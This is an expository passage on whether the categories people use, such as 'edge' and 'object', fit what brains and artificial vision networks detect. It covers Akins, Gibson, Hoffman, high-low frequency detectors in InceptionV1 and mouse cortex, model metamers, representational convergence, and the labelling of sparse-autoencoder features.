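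The redwood shows that counting can depend on our purposes, but people who count one tree and people who count ten will still walk into the same trunk. Smith could accept this, since Ross explains that, on Smith's view, we construct objects to get around in a world that already exists. Objects are useful because changes in that world can stay local, so someone can move a cup without moving the house. If every change spread instantly everywhere, as in tightly locked gears, there would be no point in telling one thing from another.

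### Senses that serve their owner

Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, argues against the third premise, that perceiving is detecting the things we describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* lists three assumptions that Akins finds in the traditional view of the senses: that each signal corresponds to a narrow range of properties outside the body, that the relations between signals mirror the relations between those properties, and that the senses add nothing of their own.

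The skin has separate receptors for warm and cold, and UC San Diego's *Representation II*, a set of lecture slides, gives three reasons they make poor thermometers. First, the number of receptors varies across the body, so the same water can feel colder on one patch of skin than on another. Second, each type responds most at an intermediate temperature, so it can fire at the same rate at two different temperatures, one below that peak and one above it. Third, the receptors respond strongly to change. If someone keeps one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in tepid water, the first hand feels cool and the second feels warm.

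Akins argues that the thermoreceptive system's job is to warn the body about damage and about changes that matter to it, so it shouldn't be seen as a defective thermometer. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because their signals concern how the world is affecting their owner. An investigator who asks which temperature a cold receptor detects is therefore asking the wrong question, even though temperature is real.

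If vision works this way too, a so-called edge cell might track something that matters to the animal but has no short human name. We would also need another explanation of where our concept of an object comes from. A person can wonder whether this is the same fly as a moment ago, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a frog can feed itself well without making that distinction. *Closing the Representational Gap* (Parchment, 2016) notes that Akins uses the term "ontological project" for the ability to impose stability and order on our conception of the world, and separates this ability from the senses' work of guiding movement.

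The slides from UC San Diego suggest two reasonable replies. A receptor whose sensitivity keeps changing could still be a detector, provided that whatever uses its signal takes the changes into account. Vision may also reach more objective things, such as tables and chairs, after a great deal of processing. A third reply is that Millikan's theory of function already treats steering behaviour as the main job of a sense. The example of the skin shows that a sense can work well without signalling properties as we name them, but not that vision never signals them.

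### Searching the brain for inherited words

In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, Buzsáki (2020) objects to the words that neuroscience took from philosophy and psychology, such as "attention", "volition" and "imagination". Researchers choose a word, look for brain activity that goes with it, and assume that the brain contains a mechanism with matching boundaries. The word then names both the thing to be explained and the explanation, as when someone says that we remember because we have memory. Buzsáki wrote most of the paper in 2001, but a journal rejected it, and the original text appeared unrevised nearly two decades later.

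Buzsáki's main example is theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus. In cats, Endre Grastyán linked it to the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, linked it to voluntary movement. Whenever Buzsáki and others tried to show that theta could occur without movement, critics answered that the animal was planning to move. After 50 years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no agreed word for what theta accompanies, perhaps because none of the words they inherited fits.

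Buzsáki wants to give up the second premise, at least in the laboratory, and build a new vocabulary from the brain's own activity. One of his suggestions is to measure how well a word fits by recording many cells at once and predicting each cell's firing twice, first from the animal's behaviour as the investigator describes it and then from the activity of the other cells. If the animal's position predicts 50 per cent of the variation in a cell's firing and the other cells predict 80 per cent, "position" leaves out something related to the firing of this group of cells. The same test could show that "edge" fits poorly, although it wouldn't supply a better word.

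Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that nobody can begin with the brain alone. They compare asking how a barn owl locates sounds in the dark with asking what a group of cells in its brain is for, given that the cells receive signals along axons of systematically varying lengths. The answer is that a sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and a longer path from that ear lets the signals from both ears arrive at a cell together. But Poeppel and Adolfi doubt anyone would have described the axons in such detail without already thinking about the owl's hearing.

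They also point out that a rough concept can be broadly right before anyone finds the mechanism, as when biologists worked out the main principles of genetics without knowing the molecular structure of genes. On this view, the circle is harmless as long as the concept can change. This is convincing about how people discover mechanisms, but it has the same limit as Mace and Roskies's argument, because needing a word to find a mechanism doesn't show that the word fits it.

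Buzsáki's criticism also applies more to some words than to others. Two laboratories may never agree on whether an animal is greedy or merely acquisitive, but they can define an edge as a difference of at least 20 between the values of neighbouring pixels and check each other's work. The criticism applies to "object" more than to "edge" but less than to "greedy".

### What an animal meets in its environment

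The psychologist James Gibson thought that theorists of vision described the world in the wrong terms. In 1979 he divided an animal's environment into a medium it moves through, such as air or water; substances, such as rock and wood; and the surfaces where the two meet. Surfaces matter because they reflect light and support the animal's feet. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson asks how an animal gets from seeing these surfaces to seeing what it can do with them.

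A surface is the outside of some substance, and it usually has a colour and a texture. Its nearest equivalent in geometry, according to Gibson's *The Meaningful Environment*, is a plane, which has no colour and nothing behind it. Gibson argues that if we perceived only the entities of physics and mathematics, we would have to impose meanings on them, whereas an animal can discover the meanings of the things in its environment.

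Surfaces can appear without edges. In the unpublished manuscript *On the Distinction between Objects and Substances*, Gibson contrasts "a stone", an object, with "stone", a substance. He observes that nearly all the photographs in a book called *Textures* show substances. Each picture shows a more or less flat surface with no visible edges, because no surface is in front of another. A theory that treats surfaces as whatever lies between edges would explain little about these pictures.

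What counts as a surface depends on scale. Suppose the height of a gravel path, measured every centimetre, is 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8 millimetres. A boot rests on the peaks and meets level ground at a height of 8 millimetres, while a small beetle meets a series of pits 6 millimetres deep. Weight matters too, since the top of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse.

Where an animal's foot will stop is a physical fact once we specify the animal's size and weight, and it would be the same if the animal were blind, so surfaces are not subjective. Gibson therefore gives us a reason to resist the bold conclusion, since animals were bumping into surfaces long before any of them could see. But an investigator who writes "surface" without giving a scale has usually assumed the human one, and may look for the wrong thing when studying a beetle's brain.

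### Contours that the image lacks

People sometimes see an edge where the image has none. In a figure by Gaetano Kanizsa, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a bright triangle whose sides continue across the blank paper between the discs. Along one of those gaps the brightness might be 90, 90, 90, 90, so the two-pixel filter would output only zeros.

Rüdiger von der Heydt, Esther Peterhans and Günter Baumgartner (1984), in *Illusory Contours and Cortical Neuron Responses*, recorded from cells in the visual cortex of alert monkeys viewing figures of this kind. In one figure, two notches faced each other across a gap, and people saw a bar between them. Some cells in V2, the area after the primary visual cortex, responded as if the bar were real. Closing the notches with thin lines, which makes the bar fade for human viewers, weakened the cells' responses. Cells in the primary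 visual cortex did not seem to respond to the illusory contours. Tai Sing Lee and My Nguyen reported in 2001 that some cells there do respond, but later than those in V2, which suggests that the signal may come back from later stages.

These recordings are a problem for the third premise, because there was no contour for the cells to detect. If an edge is a change in brightness, the cells are not edge detectors. It is more accurate to say they help produce the edge that people see. This experiment could legitimately use a category drawn from human perception, because the illusory contour was what needed explaining.

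The edges that vision adds in this illusion fit the way surfaces usually overlap. Matching notches rarely line up by accident, and the usual cause is a nearer surface that hides part of what is behind it. A visual system that completes the contour will therefore usually be right about real scenes, although it is wrong about the figure on the page.

### How far people agree

If edges were largely a matter of personal interpretation, people would draw them in different places. We can check this with the Berkeley segmentation dataset, which David Martin and colleagues introduced in 2001. It now contains 500 photographs, and about five people marked the boundaries in each one.

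Researchers compare one person's lines with those that the others drew on the same photograph, and count two lines as matching if they are within about four pixels of each other. About 90 per cent of what one person marks matches a line by at least one of the others. One person's lines also cover about 72 per cent of what the others marked. The usual summary combines the two figures:

*F* = 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72) = 0.80.

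Perfect agreement would give a score of 1. Much of the disagreement is about detail, as when one person outlines a man and another also outlines his shirt. But Xiaodi Hou, Alan Yuille and Christof Koch showed in 2013 that many of the boundaries only a few people had marked were unreliable when new viewers judged them.

The agreement is high for such an open-ended task, which shows that people were not each inventing their own boundaries. It does little to resolve the circularity worry, though, because everyone who drew the lines had human eyes and a human brain. The instructions also asked them to divide each picture into pieces that represented distinct things, so they would tend to leave out the sharp border of a shadow. A network that learned from their drawings and then ignored such borders would be reproducing a choice that the instructions had encouraged.

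### Hoffman's interface theory

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman accepts the bold conclusion and extends it to objects and even space. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular although the file is neither, and the icon is useful because it lets someone open or delete the file without knowing about the computer's voltages. Hoffman argues that evolution gave us perceptions that similarly guide useful behaviour and hide what the world is really like.

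Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash (2015), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, support this with evolutionary simulations. In one, a simulated forager wanders over a grid whose squares each hold between 0 and 10 drinks cans. It sees each square only as red or green, and its genes determine which numbers of cans look red and which look green. It earns points for the cans it collects, but having too many is as bad as having too few.

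| Cans in the square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose every number of cans is equally common. One colour scheme follows quantity, showing red for 0 to 5 cans and green for 6 to 10. Red squares are then worth 4.8 points on average and green squares 3.8, so the colours are not much help. Another scheme shows green for 3 to 7 cans and red for anything else, which makes green squares worth 8 points on average and red squares only 1.3. Over many generations, selection favoured schemes that followed the points in this way, so the successful foragers saw an empty square and a full one as the same colour.

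The result is sound, but it supports less than Hoffman claims. The successful forager isn't mistaken, since green reliably means that a square holds a middling number of cans. That category seems odd to us, but it corresponds to a real difference between squares. The simulation is good evidence for Akins's claim that senses can divide the world according to their owner's needs, but it doesn't show that the world they divide is an illusion.

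The result also depends on the forager having a single fixed need. Suppose that on hot days it earns one point for every can. Under the scheme that won before, green and red squares are now both worth 5 points on average, so the colours are useless. Under the scheme that follows quantity, green is worth 8 and red 2.5. A forager that could see the actual number of cans would do well on both kinds of day. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated a fixed perceptual system serving changing goals and found that accurate perception did better as the number of goals grew. Real animals have many goals, so this is a serious objection.

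Critics also object that the theory undermines itself. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at finches, fossils and other objects, which on Hoffman's theory are only icons. Hoffman replies that his argument needs only the abstract logic of selection, which would apply even if there were no finches. But the abstract logic doesn't determine what real payoffs are like. To show that they resemble the points in the table rather than the points on a hot day, he would need evidence about real animals in their actual surroundings.

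### What touch, instruments and physics add

Realists answer the circularity worry by pointing out that vision isn't our only way of finding boundaries. A light meter can't distinguish the shadow, paint, fold and box that all produced the same row of pixels, but other tests can.

| Boundary | A fingertip moving across it | A laser range finder | Moving the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow on a wall | Feels nothing | Distance doesn't jump | The boundary moves |
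| A change of thin paint | Feels little or nothing | Distance doesn't jump | The boundary stays |
| A fold in a card | Feels a ridge | The slope changes | The fold stays, but its contrast changes |
| A box in front of a wall | Runs off the side | Distance jumps | The box stays, but its contrast changes |
| An illusory bar | Feels nothing | Distance doesn't jump | There is no step in brightness to move |

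Touch is a stronger test of what we see because the two senses sometimes disagree. We can't feel a shadow, for example, and a hand can hit a clean window that we didn't see. Touch therefore gives us information that vision doesn't. People who have been blind from birth also have concepts of edges, surfaces and objects, so these concepts don't come from vision alone.

Touch is not completely independent of vision either. Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested five young people in India soon after operations that gave them sight for the first time. They could match one seen shape to another, and one felt shape to another, but did little better than chance at matching a felt shape to a seen one. Some improved a great deal within days. The two senses apparently don't start with a shared code, which makes their later agreement more significant. But each soon begins to influence the other, so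 they don't provide independent evidence in an ordinary adult.

Instruments are more independent of human vision. A range finder measures how long its light takes to return, and that measurement doesn't depend on the human visual cortex. Hoffman could say that the display someone has to read is only another icon, but the same would be true of electrodes and nerve cells, so the objection gives us no special reason to distrust the word "edge".

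Physics supports the realist only at the right scale. Ross points out that fundamental physics has no place for objects as we ordinarily think of them. It describes fields and treats particles as excitations in them. To identify the side of a box, we need the physics of materials, which describes where density and stiffness change and which parts move together when someone pushes. Ross doesn't deny that stones and tables exist, but a realist who appeals to physics has to state a scale, just as someone talking about surfaces does.

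For the borders of solid things at a stated scale, this refutes the bold conclusion that edges exist only for creatures that see as we do. It also suggests a way to avoid the modest one. An investigator can use a range finder to mark where distance jumps in a scene, then test whether a cell responds at those places and not at shadows or paint. The label "object border" could fail this test, and human vision would not be the source of both descriptions. Separately trained systems that found the same borders might provide another check.

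The realist reply doesn't settle how many trees Smith owned, because instruments can detect wood without showing which pieces belong to one tree. It also can't show that a cell uses the border itself and not something that usually goes with it, or explain why investigators look for these boundaries in particular. A thermal camera can find the outline of a hot pipe behind a plastered wall, and that outline is as real as the side of a box. Nobody would look for a hot-pipe cell in the human visual cortex, and rightly so, since human eyes can't detect that kind of heat. But a visual mechanism might track some real property of light or surfaces that people have no word for.

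## Do systems that learned separately arrive at the same features?

A visual mechanism may track something that people have no word for. An investigator who thinks they have found such a mechanism needs some assurance that it isn't an artefact of their method. Finding the same feature in a system that learned separately helps. A network trained on photographs and a mouse's brain have little history in common, so a feature found in both is less likely to be an accident of one training run or a product of one observer's categories.

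How strongly a shared feature counts against chance depends on what the systems have in common. Suppose one network in ten develops a certain kind of unit by chance. Two networks with nothing in common would both have it only one time in a hundred. But if both learned from the same photographs, and those photographs produce the unit in nine networks out of ten, finding it in the second network is unsurprising and is evidence about the photographs more than about vision.

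### Fifteen units that nobody expected

Some units in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. They are a good test case because the researchers were not looking for them, but found fifteen in a single layer while cataloguing the early part of the network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* contrasts them with curve detectors, which biologists had already found in animals.

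The researchers first synthesised images by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make a unit more active. Even when they also optimised for variety among the images, every image had fine detail on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The photographs that activated the units most strongly included a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. Finally, they rotated artificial patterns in front of the units. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and the units' ranges together covered the full circle.

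A toy unit shows why such a response might be useful. The unit takes eight pixels, adds up the absolute differences between neighbours in the left half, does the same in the right half, and subtracts the right total from the left.

| Eight pixels | What they show | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10, 50, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Fine detail beside a smooth area | 120 − 0 = 120 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 10, 50, 10, 50 | A smooth area beside fine detail | 0 − 120 = −120 |
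| 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50 | The same fine detail throughout | 120 − 120 = 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50 | An ordinary edge | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the first row, both halves have an average brightness of 30, so a filter that compares average brightness would miss the border. The toy unit detects that border but misses the ordinary edge in the last row. A system with both kinds of unit could detect the outline of a furry animal whether or not the wall behind it was as bright as the animal.

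InceptionV1 builds its high-low frequency detectors from two groups of units in the previous layer. One group responds to fine detail in general and the other to coarse patterns in general, both mostly regardless of orientation. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-detail group on one side of its receptive field and negative weights on the other. Its weights from the coarse group have the opposite signs. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups, in different spatial arrangements.

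The units' projective field is the main reason to think they help find object boundaries. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections from them, eight help detect some kind of boundary. These later units usually respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail, as if they used the size of the toy unit's output and ignored its sign. Some also have negative weights where an object should continue unbroken, so a change in texture there counts as evidence against an object. But the fifteen units also feed units for bumps, curves and textures, and the weights alone don't show how much removing the fifteen would harm the network's ability to find boundaries.

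The researchers found similar units in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on a very different set of photographs. The units are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all of these networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and all of them learned from pictures that people had taken.

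### A similar pattern in the mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They wanted to find which changes to an image leave a cell's response strong, without deciding beforehand what kinds of change to try. Experiments on living animals are too short to search all possible images, so they did most of the searching in a model.

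On the first day, researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of cells in its primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. Across 33,714 cells in 14 mice, the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, where 1 is the highest score the recording noise allows.

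They then used the model to synthesise the image that should excite a given cell most, followed by 20 varied images that should excite it nearly as much. The procedure adjusted the 20 images to minimise

*L* = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ/*r*\*, 0) − *λ* min *d*(*I*ᵢ, *I*ⱼ).

Here *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to image *I*ᵢ, *r*\* is the predicted response to the best image, and *d* is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response is below 85 per cent of *r*\*. The second term rewards a larger difference between the two most similar images, and *λ* sets its weight. Using the average difference instead would have let the images form a few tight clusters.

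On the second day, they showed the mice the images and recorded from the same cells. In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied images produced about 75 per cent of the response to the best image, close to the intended 85 per cent. Other images that were closer to the best one pixel by pixel, but that the model had not chosen for their effect, produced much weaker responses. The model had therefore found particular changes to the image that preserve most of the cells' response.

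For many cells, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the other accepted any piece of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built new images from a fixed part and random crops of the texture. In living mice, these drew 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely of texture drew only 31 per cent. Blanking out the fixed part of the best image cut the response to 74 per cent, and blanking out the other part cut it to 33 per cent. The cells varied continuously in how much change they tolerated, so "two-part cell" isn't a sharp category.

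Evidence for the resemblance to the network's units comes from a further analysis of 1,200 randomly chosen cells. In about 77 per cent of the cells, the part that accepted any piece of texture preferred finer detail than the fixed part.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether the division between the two parts tends to fall on the borders of objects. They used photographs of birds in which people had marked every pixel as bird or background. From more than a million crops of these photographs, they selected the 100 that the model predicted would most excite each cell. For 51.4 per cent of the cells, the division lined up with the bird's outline better in these crops than in random ones, and for 4.9 per cent it lined up worse. When they replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes, the best crop contained a border for 99.1 per cent of the cells, but the cells' two parts followed the fine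 and coarse stripes, regardless of which filled the bird.

Tests in living mice confirmed that the synthesised images work and that both parts are needed. The alignment with birds' outlines is a prediction of the model, which Ding and colleagues did not check in the mice. The idea that these cells help a mouse separate objects from their backgrounds is an interpretation of that prediction. It is reasonable, because other studies have found that mice can use texture to do this, but the mice in this experiment had no objects to find. The result with stripes also suggests that "border between fine and coarse texture" describes the cells better than "object border".

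The match with the network is partial too. The smooth side of a mouse cell's receptive field responds to a specific pattern, while the network's units accept coarse patterns in general. It is also unclear whether the wiring is similar. Ding and colleagues examined a detailed map of connections in one mouse and found that cells tend to tolerate more change than the cells that feed them. They did not find the arrangement seen in InceptionV1, where one group of inputs handles fine detail and another handles coarse patterns. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding, Tran and colleagues suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems. In the published article, they say only that this kind of cell may be common to both, which fits the evidence better.

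### Images that one network recognises and people do not

Two systems can share a feature and still differ in what they ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used model metamers, which are images that produce almost the same activity at some stage of a network as a different, natural image does. The rows [10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50] and [110, 110, 110, 150, 150, 150] are metamers for the two-pixel filter because its output is the same for both.

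Feather and colleagues made each metamer by recording a network's activity at one stage in response to a photograph, then adjusting random noise until it produced matching activity at that stage. Later stages receive only that stage's output, so the network classified the adjusted noise as it had the photograph. If the network discards only what people discard, people should also recognise the photographed object in the adjusted noise.

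People sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks, but did progressively worse with those from later stages and were close to guessing by the last. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without category labels produced the same pattern, so labels were not the cause. Training networks to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their images made their metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs.

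Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to it, and comparisons based on photographs can miss this. Four of the first five networks tested were among the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting responses in the brain's visual areas.

This is strong evidence against assuming that systems that agree about photographs have learned the same thing. It is weaker evidence against the match between InceptionV1 and the mouse, because high-low frequency detectors sit about a third of the way through their networks and the worst failures come near the end. But early metamers are recognisable partly because the early stages discard little information, and a stage that copied the image unchanged would pass the test perfectly. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make the equivalent images for a human brain,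 so people might have blind spots of their own. They doubt that every recognition system must have them, because changes to a network's training or design can reduce them.

### Do whole representations agree?

Other researchers compare a layer's activity as a whole. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their internal activity converges on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data. It suggests that networks resemble brains because both handle similar tasks and data.

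Whether the evidence shows that separately trained systems learn the same features depends on what counts as the same. Suppose one network places a cat, a dog and a car at positions 0, 1 and 5 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. In both networks, the cat and the dog are nearest to each other, and the car is nearest to the dog. But the relative distances differ, because the gap between dog and car is four times the gap between cat and dog in the first network and twice that gap in the second.

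Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can seem to agree more when they don't. First, on many measures, the score that unrelated networks get by chance rises with the number of units. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks have more layers. Suppose a pair of unrelated layers has a one in a hundred chance of reaching a certain high score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and if the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would reach that score would be 76 per cent. With 24 layers each, there are 576 pairs and the chance is 99.7 per cent.

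Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the images in one network, which destroys any real agreement, and repeating the whole search to see how much agreement chance alone would produce. After the correction, measures that compare all the distances at once mostly stopped rising with network size. The networks still matched in which images were neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours.

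That result may not be final. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survive the correction differ from those that fail in both the scale they look at and what they compare. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and agreement into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that it is still unclear whether networks agree on overall distances, and that the studies conflict partly because some set a stricter standard than others. Networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on every distance.

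Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined which features vision networks share. They described how each of 162 networks groups 22,248 pictures of objects, using 50 dimensions per network, such as one that is high for pictures of animals. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other networks, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. The highest score was 0.54. Dimensions that recurred often better predicted the activity of cells in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, and people found them far easier to interpret. Yet dimensions peculiar to one network accounted for just as much of how that network grouped the pictures as the ones that recurred often. The networks therefore do share some features, but studying only those would miss a good deal of what each network does.

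### What else the systems have in common

Agreement might come from shared training images. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested this by training three copies of the same network, one on ten million ordinary photographs, one on as many satellite images and one on as many microscope images of cells. They measured how well each copy's activity predicted human brain activity. All three predicted it better as training went on, even though human vision doesn't develop from microscope images. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs did best, even for the primary visual cortex. So some of the resemblance comes from patterns that very different images share, and some depends on training with pictures of things people usually see.

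A network trained on photographs could learn high-low frequency detectors because photographers like to put a sharp subject in front of a background that is out of focus and therefore blurred. Mice help test this possibility because their visual systems developed without photographs. The recording session was probably too short to create the cells' preferences, although the photographs shown to the mice did limit which preferences could be found with the predictive model.

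Agreement could also come from a shared architecture. In a convolutional network, each early unit receives input from a small patch of the image, as a cell in the visual cortex does, so it can only learn local patterns. Even random weights can produce some selectivity, as in the face-selective units of a shuffled AlexNet. But Mahner and colleagues found that architecture alone did not explain the agreement they measured. Untrained networks scored close to chance, and among 64 networks trained on the same classification task, the type of architecture made no detectable difference. Those results concern the last stage before a network's output and may not hold for features as early as high-low frequency detectors.

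Third, researchers may find the same thing because they search in the same way. The InceptionV1 researchers and Ding's team both adjusted the pixels of an image to excite a unit in a convolutional network, and both rewarded variety. If this procedure tended to produce two-part images, it would have produced them in both studies. Ding and colleagues have good evidence against this. They ran the same procedure on simulated simple and complex cells, and it correctly returned plain stripes, with almost no difference in fineness between the two parts. Other ways of synthesising the images gave similar results, as did a predictive model with a different architecture. Most importantly, real cells responded to the images.

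These checks show that the pattern isn't an artifact of the search, but not how typical the match is, because people usually overlook the absence of a resemblance while noticing a striking one. Judging how far the mouse and the network agree in general would also require counting the cells with no counterpart in the network and the units with no counterpart in the mouse.

### From agreement to purpose

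The mouse and the network both detect places in a scene where fine detail gives way to smoothness. This suggests that such transitions are a regular enough property of light and surfaces for very different learners to pick up. The feature is hard to dismiss as a projection of human categories, because the InceptionV1 researchers had not expected it and the mouse has no concept of spatial frequency.

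Agreement between networks doesn't show that they all represent a single underlying reality, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects to that inference. Adding more networks doesn't solve Fodor's problem about the frog's flies either. If every change from fine to coarse texture in the training images were also the border of an object, a thousand networks would be no more help than one in deciding whether a feature represents texture borders or object borders. Agreement is also weak evidence about features that people don't care about. Mahner and colleagues note that their networks were mostly built for tasks that humans find useful and tested on everyday objects.

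Systems that share a feature may use it for different purposes. Edge-like filters, for example, arise under many training goals. A signal for changes in texture could help one system find outlines and help another judge which things are in focus, and therefore how far away they are. It could also be a by-product in both systems, if it is easy to build from units that respond to fine and coarse patterns.

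An experimenter could test what the mouse's two-part cells contribute by training mice to find shapes that differ from the background only in texture and others that differ only in brightness, then silencing the cells. If the mice could no longer find the texture shapes but still found the brightness shapes, that would be evidence that the cells help with segmentation. The same test would be much easier in InceptionV1, and the results could differ.

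## How well do human words fit what artificial networks learn?

Fifteen units in InceptionV1 respond to a change from fine detail to smoothness. English had no word for this change, so the researchers who found the units named them "high-low frequency detectors". They settled on the name after several kinds of test, but few units are studied that closely. Researchers now extract thousands or even millions of features from a single network, and most labels come from a quick look at some examples or from another AI model.

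### What the best examples leave out

Labeling a unit from the photographs that activate it most can mislead. Suppose a set of 100,000 photographs includes 2,000 that show dogs, and a unit is active for 1,000 photographs in the set, only 300 of which show dogs. If the 20 photographs that activate it most all show dogs, a researcher who looks only at those 20 might call the unit a "dog detector."

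A label's precision is the share of images that activate the unit which also fit the label, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent. Its recall is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, here 300 out of 2,000, or 15 per cent. Both figures are low, but the label still carries some information, since a photograph that activates the unit is 15 times as likely to show a dog as one picked at random.

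Now suppose somebody notices that 900 of the 1,000 active images show something shaggy: the 300 dogs, plus 600 rugs, Highland cattle and woolly hats. The whole set contains 1,200 images of shaggy things.

| Label | Active images that fit | All images that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 300 | 2,000 | 30% | 15% |
| "Shaggy" | 900 | 1,200 | 90% | 75% |

"Shaggy" is clearly the better label, but the comparison depends on the photographs. If the set had left out the 800 shaggy things that aren't dogs, the unit would have been active for only 400 images, 300 of them shaggy dogs. Both labels would then have a precision of 75 per cent, although the unit is the same. Their recall would still differ, at 15 per cent for "dog" and 75 per cent for "shaggy". But a researcher who looks only at active images can't measure recall, because those images leave out the 1,700 dogs that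 didn't activate the unit.

Labels for real networks also change with the dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a survey of how interpretation methods fail, cites examples from vision and language. In 2023, Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations of the same image classifier could change a great deal with a different set of labelled images. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a similar problem in BERT, a language model. The sentences that activated a unit most strongly could suggest a clear theme within each collection of text, but the theme differed between collections.

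The label a unit gets also depends on which labels are available. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Network Dissection, a method for labelling units in vision networks, matches them against a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. If that vocabulary included "dog" but not "shaggy", the method might label a unit "dog" even if it responded to anything shaggy.

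### Splitting activity into features

Some units respond to several unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. No single word fits such a unit, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for features spread across a whole layer. It rewrites the layer's activity **x** as a sum of learned patterns:

**x** ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ.

Each **d**ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity across the layer, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training works much like Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but uses the network's activity instead of patches of photographs. It sets most of the *f*ᵢ to zero, either by penalising their total or by keeping only the largest few.

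A two-unit layer shows what the method assumes. Suppose the learned patterns are "cat" (1, 0), "car" (0, 1) and "dog" (0.71, 0.71), and the layer's activity is (5, 5). Five parts "cat" plus five parts "car" would reproduce this activity with a total strength of 10, while about seven parts "dog" would reproduce it with a total of about 7. The penalty on total strength therefore favours "dog", even if the photograph shows a cat sitting on a car. That choice will usually be right if cats and cars rarely appear together.

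In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that everyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is relying on a theory. Using the method means assuming that features are rarely active and that they add together. Some popular versions also rest on the assumption that weak activity is unimportant, which Sejnowski and Lehky doubted for cells in the visual cortex.

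The researcher also decides how many features the autoencoder can have. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic. An autoencoder with about a million features had one for San Francisco, one with four million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers tend to treat this splitting as a defect because they assume there is one correct set of features. None of these autoencoders need be wrong, but the splitting makes a "San Francisco" feature poor evidence that the network itself has a single concept of San Francisco.

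### Labels written by another model

No one can read examples for a million features, so researchers have automated the job and tested this mostly on language models. A second language model receives passages of text in which a feature was active, with the strength of its activity at each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a short description of the feature. A model then predicts the feature's activity on other passages from that description alone. In the original version, the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

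Making such predictions for every token takes a lot of computation. Two other tests need less. In "detection", the model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activated the feature. A common score for both is the chance that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect sorting.

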